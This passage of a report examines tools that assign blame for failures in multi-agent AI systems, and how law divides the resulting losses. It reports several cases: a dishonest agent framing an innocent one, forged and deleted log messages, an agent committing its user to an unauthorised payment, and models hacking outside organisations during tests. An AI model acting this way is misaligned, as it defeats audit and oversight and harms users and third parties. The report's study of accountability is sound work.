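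Zheng and colleagues instead examined the internal activity of small open models. A simple classifier trained on the activity of a model with 7 billion parameters found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model. They conclude that the model has information about the mistake that doesn't appear in its answer. That is plausible, but the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where in a run mistakes usually occur.

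### Fuller records and replay

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. For the sales agent, such a log would show the request for collection by Thursday 18:00 but might leave out the order the agent had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the benchmark's runs, a developer cannot reliably identify the mistake from these logs.

TraceElephant therefore also records each agent's instructions, the exact input it received, its settings and the design of the system. With only the agents' outputs, the best log-reading tool named the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. With the full record, it reached 65.9% and 30.3%. The inputs mattered most for finding the step, since removing only them cut step accuracy to 19%.

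These results come from tests in which the tool also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. An investigator usually knows that a delivery was late or a robot crashed, but may not know what each agent should have done instead.

Chen and colleagues then let the tool test the steps it had flagged by changing a step and rerunning the system from there. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy hardly changed. The gain was small partly because replay can only check steps the tool has already flagged. Replay can also confirm too many of them, since, as *SIRCA* (2026) points out, a test of the final outcome alone often can't separate the origin of an error from the steps that pass it on. In the hospital case, correcting either the order or the collection time would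 have got the kits there by Thursday evening.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a transcript alone isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to change that thing and run the agent again, or to use a method that such experiments have validated. They also want evidence that the rerun starts from the same state as the original, and they found no replay method for which this had been measured.

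A restored run can behave differently from the original if the snapshot leaves out the position in the sequence of random numbers. In their own test, the researchers saved 24 states of a simulated system in which tools failed at random, then restored each state and compared it with the run that had continued without interruption. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs behaved differently from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. Saving the random-number position removed every difference. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem.

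The test used no language model, and the task's final result was the same every time. It therefore shows only that nobody has properly checked how faithful published replays are, not that those replays reached wrong conclusions.

### When several answers are right

Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what the tools should find. Suppose a research agent retrieves a wrong figure in step 3, an analyst uses it in step 5, and a checking agent approves the result in step 7. Who&When defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is step 3. TraceElephant defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, which is step 7 if the checking agent's job was to catch such errors. The same answer could therefore be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

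Experts often choose different steps even when they follow the same instructions. MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, contains 289 runs. Three experts marked each run independently and could flag any number of steps. Of the steps flagged, 16.2% were chosen by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

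Newer tests therefore allow more than one answer. *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts any of a set of agents and steps as correct, and *DeFA* (2026) also reports how often a tool gets within one or three steps of the correct one. MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them and asks each model three times for its own ranking. A score of 1 means that the model put the steps in the ideal order, and the top places count most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs of hand-designed teams and 0.79 on those of generated teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. The best groups of three different models scored slightly higher, at 0.50 and 0.82.

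In and colleagues conclude that results on earlier benchmarks were poor because the benchmarks assumed a single right answer, not because the models were weak. The results partly support this. Models often find steps that experts also consider faulty, and a ranked list makes better use of this than a single name. But 0.44 on long runs is still far from agreement. The experts, like the models, had only read the logs, so agreement between them doesn't show that changing the step would have saved the run.

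### How Audita works

Most of these tools treat the log as accurate and look for a single responsible agent. Du and Chen designed Audita for incidents in which the parties dispute the log and several agents, or none, may be responsible. Each message in Audita includes its sender's signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and the change it is meant to bring about, such as moving a robot into an aisle. Audita regularly seals the record so that later deletions are detectable.

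The operator defines the harm, for example a person coming within half a metre of a moving robot. Audita traces the messages back from that event and checks whether each command took effect. In the late-command version of the warehouse accident, it would drop the charging agent's rejected order. Audita then tests the remaining acts by combining the Halpern–Pearl definition with replay, and gives each confirmed cause a degree of responsibility.

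Audita tests separately whether each agent did its duty. Someone has to declare beforehand what each agent must do, in a form that a program can check from the messages the agent received and sent. For example, an agent that solves a problem might have to give the same answer as its own working. Audita finds an agent culpable only if it broke a declared duty and was a cause of the harm. It can therefore report that an agent broke a duty without affecting the outcome, or that it contributed to the harm while fulfilling every duty.

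Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones. If two agents each have a true degree of 1/2 and a method gives both 0, its error is 1.

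They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents with structures such as two commands that were each enough to cause the accident, a command that never took effect, and a missing halt. They based most of the structures on 42 public records of real accidents. The table shows the average errors on both tests.

| Method | Mathematics team | CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
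| Replay with one step changed | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, knows the correct answer | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 | Not reported |

Du and Chen planted only one fault in each of the mathematics failures, so they expected few to have joint causes. They report that 95–98% did, but their counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. In each of these cases, a solver and the aggregator were both causes. For example, two solvers might correctly answer 42 and a third answer 48, and the aggregator might report 48 when it should report the majority answer. A tool that names only the third solver would miss the aggregator's error.

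In another 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent contributed. Audita named no agent, but the language-model judges named one every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". In a scenario where a worker was struck during maintenance because an agent had failed to send a halt, the judges named the wrong agent in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the silent agent as a candidate.

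Audita also withstood tampering. Forged messages failed the signature check and changed nothing. In an unsigned copy of the log, the same forgeries made an innocent agent look guilty in all 450 attempts. When somebody deleted messages, Audita reported a range of possible degrees instead of a single number.

A dishonest agent with a valid signature is harder to deal with, because it can make an innocent agent's message a real cause of the harm. It does this by following a rule such as "if the other agent sends its usual message, give the dangerous command; otherwise behave". This tactic worked in all 600 of Du and Chen's trials, but Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no duty.

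### How far the Audita results go

Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench is good evidence that the program correctly applies Du and Chen's definition of responsibility, which assigns a degree of responsibility only to agents that were causes of the harm and had broken a declared duty. Du and Chen computed the benchmark's true answers from the same definition, using separate code, so the score is no evidence that a judge, an insurer or an engineer would accept that definition.

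The choice of definition also explains much of Audita's lead. Without the duties, its error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408, the same as for replay with one step changed. The Shapley method ignores duties, yet its error was only 0.223, and with the smallest model it beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111. A version of the Shapley method that excluded agents that breached no duty would be a better comparison, but Du and Chen don't report one.

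The finding about joint causes depends on the team's design too. Every answer had to pass through an aggregator that could have stopped most errors by doing its duty, so it was bound to be a cause of most failures. A team without such a checkpoint might have far fewer joint causes. Du and Chen find a hint of the same pattern in the Who&When runs. In 58.7% of them, an agent meant to check or coordinate stayed silent during the fatal mistake and was not the labelled culprit. But Du and Chen inferred these roles from the agents' names and didn't test whether stepping in would have helped.

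The problems were also limited to school mathematics, and the models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, date from 2024. As a judge, the largest of them named the right agent in at most 51% of Who&When runs, well below what recent models achieve. Recent models may also be better at saying when nobody was responsible. Audita could hardly fail the test with 300 blameless accidents, because no agent's message led to the harm, leaving Audita nothing to trace.

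None of the 42 real accident records contained overdetermination, one of the structures on which the rival methods did worst. Du and Chen included it because legal scholars and philosophers consider it important. They have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or on a company's working systems.

Audita's guarantees hold only if the record contains all influence between agents, the investigator can rerun the system exactly (rarely possible when another company hosts the model), and nobody steals a signing key. When the researchers moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but still blamed no innocent agent. The calculation time roughly doubles with each additional suspect, rising from about a second with 8 suspects to 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 suspects would take more than an hour and 30 about seven weeks.

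The most important limit is that whoever writes the duties has a large influence on who is found at fault. When Du and Chen kept the facts of an incident the same but changed the declared duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the hospital case, the sales agent did its duty if that duty was to send goods out before the deadline in the order, but failed if it was to ask about any time without a clear meaning. The causes of the delay are the same either way.

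Better software can't remove this problem entirely. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can both clear every agent that follows its rules and flag every agent whose wrong answer causes harm. A solver that follows all its rules, reasons consistently and still gives a harmful wrong answer would have to be both cleared and flagged.

### Debugging, internal inquiries and disputes

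The current tools are good enough for debugging. An engineer can change the suspected step, rerun the system and see whether the failure disappears, so a wrong suggestion only wastes some time. A tool that identifies the right step 35–50% of the time is therefore useful, especially if it gives a short ranked list. The engineer can get more accurate suggestions by recording what each agent received and by asking models from different companies.

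An internal inquiry has more serious consequences, because an employee may lose a job or a supplier a contract. The company has all of its own logs and can often rerun its agents. Before relying on a tool, the company should test it on past incidents in which an outside event caused the failure, and count how often the tool still names an agent. It should also assess agents against the duties that applied on the day of the incident, since someone who writes the duties afterwards can choose the culprit. People should then check the evidence against each agent the tool names, and look for agents that should have acted but sent no message.

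In a dispute between firms, each side can object to the other's log, account of the duties and reruns of the agents. A language model's reading of one firm's log doesn't resolve any of these objections. A tool like Audita could resolve them if all the firms had signed their messages, kept them in a shared record and agreed on the duties in advance, and if an independent expert could rerun the agents. Even then, Du and Chen intend its findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a division of legal liability. Firms without such records can still use an automatic tool to decide which steps to examine and which documents to demand from the other side.

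## How the law divides the loss

To recover money in court, someone who has suffered a loss needs a claim that the law recognises, and each kind of claim requires different proof. Showing which systems caused the loss is not enough. In the case of the late surgical kits, the hospital has a good claim against the buyer, even though the buyer did nothing wrong. It probably has no claim against the carrier, whose truck stood still all night.

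### Contract

A party that sues in contract has to prove that there was an agreement, that the other side broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. It usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the hospital can claim its $12,000 from the buyer. But only the parties to a contract can usually sue on it. The hospital has no contract with the supplier or the carrier, and the patients have none with any company that ran an agent.

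The buyer's claim against the supplier depends on what "deadline" meant. English and American courts generally ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words, regardless of what either side had in mind. If companies in this trade normally use "deadline" for the time of arrival, the supplier broke its promise. If both readings are equally reasonable, there may be no binding agreement on the point. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, a buyer and a seller agreed on the sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay about two months apart, and each side meant a different one. The buyer did not have to accept the cotton from the later ship.

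A party that breaks a contract also owes only for losses that both sides could have expected. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who would copy it. The mill stood idle, but the carrier did not owe the lost profits, because it had no reason to know that the mill had no spare. The carrier in the hospital case could make a similar argument, because its agent received a collection time but no information about any operations.

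Agents can also make agreements their users don't want. *Acting with AI* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to approach the organisers but not to agree to the payment. An unauthorised deal can still bind a principal who made it look as though the agent had authority, and it is unclear when giving software an email account creates that appearance.

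### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether a contract made by two programs should stand when the price was about 250 times too high. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the old orders ran out over the next six days.

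On 19 April, because the market was thin, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether and might not be able to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, the exchange charged the customers about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

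Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine replied that the sales were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

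Four of the five judges looked to the programmer, Boonen. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so B2C2's knowledge and intent depended on his. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such a price, and whether he had set it to exploit that. They found that he had not. He chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The judges counted what he knew up to the moment of the trades, so B2C2 could have lost if he had learned of Quoine's failure on 18 April and let the program run to profit from it.

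The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would not fail, but had not been mistaken about the terms. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2, and the courts left the amount of damages to be decided later. Quoine's forgotten change and B2C2's fallback price both helped cause the trades, but the judges found nothing improper in what B2C2 had done.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen's reaction made this easy to answer, because at 6:15 the next morning he had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered the email irrelevant because Boonen sent it after the trades. Mance thought that B2C2 should not keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as an error, at least when reversing it would hurt nobody else. "Computers are outworkers,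 not overlords", he wrote. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them without a final check, and that a court should not add one afterwards.

The two approaches would probably give different results for the textbook that reached $23.7 million on Amazon. Suppose a library's purchasing agent had bought it. Under the majority's approach, the library would have to show that whoever wrote bordeebook's pricing rule knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would pay such a price. That person had probably never imagined a price that high. Under Mance's approach, the library could undo the sale.

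The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to language-model agents, because the same input can produce different outputs and nobody programs their prices line by line. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could "be said to have a mind of its own". A court might consider what was known by the developer or by the employee who wrote the agent's instructions. Mance's test would not require the court to choose between them, but it would leave companies less certain that a deal made by their agents will stand.

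### Negligence

A claimant who has no contract with the defendant usually has to sue in negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. *Acting with AI* explains that foreseeability is hard to prove with agents, because a developer can't predict which false statement a model will produce and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough if failures of that general type were foreseeable. *Acting with AI* accepts that this argument helps to establish a duty, but says it doesn't help to divide fault among several parties.

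Negligence law in England and the United States also rarely covers purely financial loss between strangers. Even if the carrier had been careless, the hospital probably couldn't recover the $12,000 from it. A patient whose illness got worse during the delay would have a better claim, because a worsened illness is a physical injury.

When several systems are involved, the claimant also needs to know what each company did wrong. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed at each handoff, proving which agent caused the harm is nearly impossible, and a court has no evidence for dividing fault. Courts can order defendants to hand over documents, but the claimant must first find out whom to sue.

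When an AI agent harms an outsider even though everyone took reasonable care, the injured party bears the loss unless a rule stricter than negligence applies. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, doubts that negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

### Product liability

In American product liability, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design, or warnings. Gabison and Xian point out that the claimant can sue any company in the supply chain, usually without having to prove carelessness. Claims about design are often closer to negligence claims, because courts compare the product with safer designs.

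Whether an AI agent is a product is disputed. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. A claim about a service usually requires proof of negligence. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app, but that was an early ruling about a single system.

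Liability is also harder to assign when an agent chooses its components while running. American law generally doesn't hold the maker of a sound component responsible for a defect in the finished product unless that maker helped to integrate the component, so the claimant sues the assembler instead. Srinivasan doubts that this works when an orchestrator picks other companies' agents, because the orchestrator's developer never specified them. A court could treat the procedure for picking agents as part of the orchestrator's design. If the conference organiser's orchestrator could hire an untested translator for a list of allergies, the claimant could argue that a safer design would have prevented this.

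### Liability for another's acts

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The claimant must prove that the employee did something wrong and that it was part of the job. An AI agent is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong, so the rule doesn't apply directly. A court can instead treat the agent's output as the company's own act. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

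Some writers would extend vicarious liability to AI agents. Gabison and Xian would apply it where the principal has enough control over the agent, as an employer has over an employee. *Acting with AI* borrows an exception for employees who leave their work to pursue their own business. When an agent similarly abandons its task, the paper also turns to the developer's strict liability for its product.

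Longer chains weaken this claim. Another company's agent resembles an outside contractor more than an employee, and whoever hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Srinivasan adds that nobody may have authorised the later handoffs. American courts can also hold people liable for acting under a common plan or for knowingly giving a wrongdoer substantial help, but either is hard to prove against a company that didn't know the other agents existed.

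### California's ban on blaming the AI

Defendants in California can't avoid these claims by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. AB 316 added this ban to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026, and it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, defendants can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

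If the hospital case came before a California court, the supplier couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its sales agent had chosen the carrier on its own, but it could argue that the buyer's order was ambiguous.

Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. Its wording suggests that all three do, because it covers every defendant whose system allegedly caused the harm. The larger gap is that the statute has no rule for dividing the loss among the companies, and each can still blame the other two.

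### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent first sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product.

The final text, from the Council of the EU (2024), counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that such a company is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

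Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work. The hospital therefore can't use it to recover $12,000. The commercial grower can't claim for the seedlings that died when the ventilation and misting agents worked against each other, although a hobby gardener with the same two systems could.

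The directive's definition of a defect makes it unusually helpful in cases like the greenhouse. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. A ventilation agent could therefore be defective even if it passed every test when tested alone. The court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

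The law is less clear about who is liable for an agent that another agent picked. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it connected the component to its product, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. The directive's preamble gives the example of a smart television that the maker presents as including a video app, which the owner has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, both companies are liable. By analogy, a developer that advertises its orchestrator as able to hire agents from a certain directory would probably be liable for defective ones. It probably would not be liable for agents from a directory that the customer added without its agreement.

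Other rules help claimants who lack information. If a claimant can't identify a liable firm in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within one month is liable. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can also ask for relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The duty to disclose applies to defendants, so someone harmed by a chain of agents may have to sue several firms to see all the logs.

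The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, a court presumes that the defect caused the damage. It can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

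A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter for agents that fail only in combinations nobody has seen before, although member states may remove it for some products. A manufacturer generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software it still controlled. It also can't reduce what it owes the injured person by pointing to a third party's conduct or a contract term.

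A directive works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December. Germany's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), had its first reading in the Bundestag on 4 March and should take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). The bill was still going through parliament in June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *German businesses must assess product liability frameworks ahead of EU deadline* warns that national choices may create different risks in different countries. If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until national law contains it.

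Companies and people with purely financial losses still depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided. One Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

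### Joint and several liability

Suppose an automated forklift hits a lorry driver at a warehouse, and her loss comes to $900,000. A court finds the firm whose agent planned the forklift's route 50% at fault, the forklift's maker 30%, and the warehouse 20%. The routing firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the driver can claim the whole $900,000 from either the maker or the warehouse. If she claims it from the warehouse, the warehouse can demand contribution, a payment from another liable party towards that party's share. The insolvent firm's $450,000 is usually divided between the other two in proportion to their fault, 30 to 20. The maker therefore pays $270,000 for its own share and $270,000 of the insolvent firm's, or $540,000 in total. The warehouse pays $180,000 for its own share and $180,000 of the insolvent firm's, or $360,000 in total.

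Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The maker pays $270,000 and the warehouse $180,000, so the driver recovers $450,000 and bears the other half of her loss.

California mixes the two rules in negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the driver's loss is economic, the two solvent companies must cover all of it, plus their own 30% and 20% shares of the remaining $300,000.

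| Rule | Forklift's maker pays | Warehouse pays | Driver recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $540,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $450,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Several liability | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |

When more than one company is liable, the EU directive makes them jointly and severally liable to the injured person and leaves contribution largely to national law. Under its one special rule for software, a small firm that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer of the whole product that the manufacturer won't seek contribution from it. The injured person can still sue the small firm.

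A right to contribution is of little use against a company that nobody can find. If the routing firm had been solvent but anonymous, and reachable only through an agent listed in an open directory, the maker and the warehouse would still have had to pay the same amounts.

### When nobody knows which system caused the harm

Suppose two companies' agents each carelessly sent the forklift an order, and the controller followed only one but kept no record of which. The driver then can't prove which order caused the injury. In a case of overdetermination, by contrast, both orders would have taken effect, and the NESS test would count each as a cause.

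In *Summers v Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. On that reasoning, the driver could recover damages from either company.

The rule depends on both defendants having been careless. It would not help if an orchestrator had consulted ten agents and only one of their owners had been careless, because applying it would make nine innocent companies pay. It also works best when the claimant can bring every possible culprit to court, which is difficult when the agents found each other online.

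Market-share liability goes further. *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that many companies had sold to prevent miscarriages. It later caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. By then the daughters often couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. On a loss of $900,000, a company with 10% of the market would owe $90,000.

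This made sense because the pills were interchangeable and equally dangerous. Two companies' agents usually differ in their models, instructions and permissions, and the companies' market shares are weak evidence of which agent sent a particular order. The rule might suit firms that all sold copies of the same flawed open model, but courts have rarely applied it beyond DES.

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed treating providers who cooperate as a single "commercial and technological unit". The injured party would have to show that at least one part of the unit had caused the damage in a way that made its provider liable, but not which part. All the providers would then be jointly and severally liable. A court would decide whether products form a unit by considering whether the companies marketed them together, how much the products depended on each other technically,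 and how specific their combination was.

If two developers had sold the ventilation and misting agents as a matching pair, the agents would probably form a unit, but two agents that connected once through an open directory probably would not. The proposal therefore helps most when the companies chose to work together, and it leaves out many of the combinations that agents form by themselves. The new Product Liability Directive doesn't include it.

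### The American debate in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found that nobody could say with confidence who was liable. By October the Trump administration was relying on liability to keep AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules.

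That argument assumes existing law covers what agents do. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that if an agent did something a person could go to prison for, possibly "no one could be liable under current law". A victim could still, in principle, sue for negligence. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI should not have tested its models' hacking skills with safeguards off and a way out to the internet. But Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness, and the outside investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

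Two proposals in Congress differ on when a developer would be liable. Under a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's draft would spare victims the argument about safeguards, but it would also make careful developers pay. Because both proposals focus on the developer, they fit the attack on Hugging Face, where one company had built and was running all the agents, better than they fit a case involving a chain of agents from three companies.

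The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill before the U.S. Congress, has separate provisions on the liability of developers and deployers. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle the dispute over whether they are products or services. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a federal bill with matching provisions. The bill it describes would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep stronger protections.

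Another Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the federal standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and permissions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, still expects disputes about agents that misunderstand their instructions. An agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" could book a much more expensive one than the user expected. Verified permissions would show that the agent was allowed to book a hotel, but not whether the user or the developer should pay for the misunderstanding.

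### Three proposals for dividing the loss

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose a rule for harm caused by agents from several developers when no person combined them. The options are joint and several liability, liability shared in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility.

Joint liability is best for the injured person, who can collect the whole loss from one solvent company. The companies then argue about their shares, which they can do better than the injured person because they have the logs. Joint liability also gives each company a reason to avoid partners that couldn't pay. But a company can't check the finances of another agent's owner if the agents find each other in the middle of a task. In the forklift case, the warehouse was only 20% at fault, but it would have had to pay the full $900,000 if the maker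 had also been insolvent. Small firms might respond to this risk by refusing to connect their agents to anyone else's. Joint liability also doesn't help a claimant who can't yet prove that any particular company is liable.

Proportional shares are fairer to the companies, since each pays only for its own fault and a minor participant can predict its costs. But the injured person bears the risk that a company is insolvent or can't be found. If five companies are each 20% at fault and two can't be traced, the injured person loses 40% of the compensation. The court also needs percentages of fault, which degrees of responsibility and Shapley values can't provide.

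The case for proportional shares is strongest when companies sue one another over financial losses, because they chose to connect their systems and could have asked for guarantees or bought insurance. Joint liability is the better rule for injuries to outsiders, such as a lorry driver or a patient, who made no such choice.

A presumption against the orchestrator's developer would give the injured person an obvious company to sue. That developer wrote the procedure for choosing other agents, and may be the only party able to record the whole chain. But the developer may not be the party most at fault. In the allergy case, the conference organiser had let its orchestrator hire from an open directory. In the hospital case, the supplier's staff had ignored a complaint about the "deadline" field, and the developer of the sales agent may never have heard about the complaint. Some systems also have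 no orchestrator. In the bookseller and greenhouse cases, neither of the two programs directed the other.

The developer could rebut the presumption in the first two cases, but the deployer might hold the evidence needed to do so. A narrower presumption would apply only when the orchestrator's records are missing, and would count against whichever company was supposed to keep them. A careful company would face little risk, because its records would show what had happened.

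## Settling responsibility before systems interact

Companies can settle many disputes about their agents before any harm occurs by agreeing on who tests the agents together, who may stop them, who keeps the records and who pays for damage. How much they can arrange depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share rules, or agents may interact in an open environment with no common authority.

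| Setting | Who can test the combination | Who can stop it | Who keeps the record | Who pays for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, which may recover money from its vendors |
| Shared rules | The members, in joint tests | Each member for its own agents, and sometimes a platform for all of them | Each member keeps its part of a shared record | The member named in the agreement, though outsiders rely on the general law |
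| No common authority | Nobody, though each company can test its agent against stand-ins | Each company, for its own agents only | Each company, for its own side only | Whoever the injured party can find and successfully sue |

A company can be wrong about which setting it is in. Suppose it builds a customer service agent for human callers, and a customer has an AI agent make the call. The company's agent is now dealing with an agent the company doesn't govern, perhaps without anyone noticing.

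### One organisation governs every agent

The simplest arrangement inside a company is to give each agent a named owner who answers for its settings and behaviour. This fails if agents share a login. Suppose a pricing agent and a stock agent both use the account "ops-bot", and one of them deletes the price list. The log records only that ops-bot did it, so nobody can tell which owner should answer. The arrangement also fails if one agent works for several people and nobody records whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues say mature technology for closing such gaps already exists.

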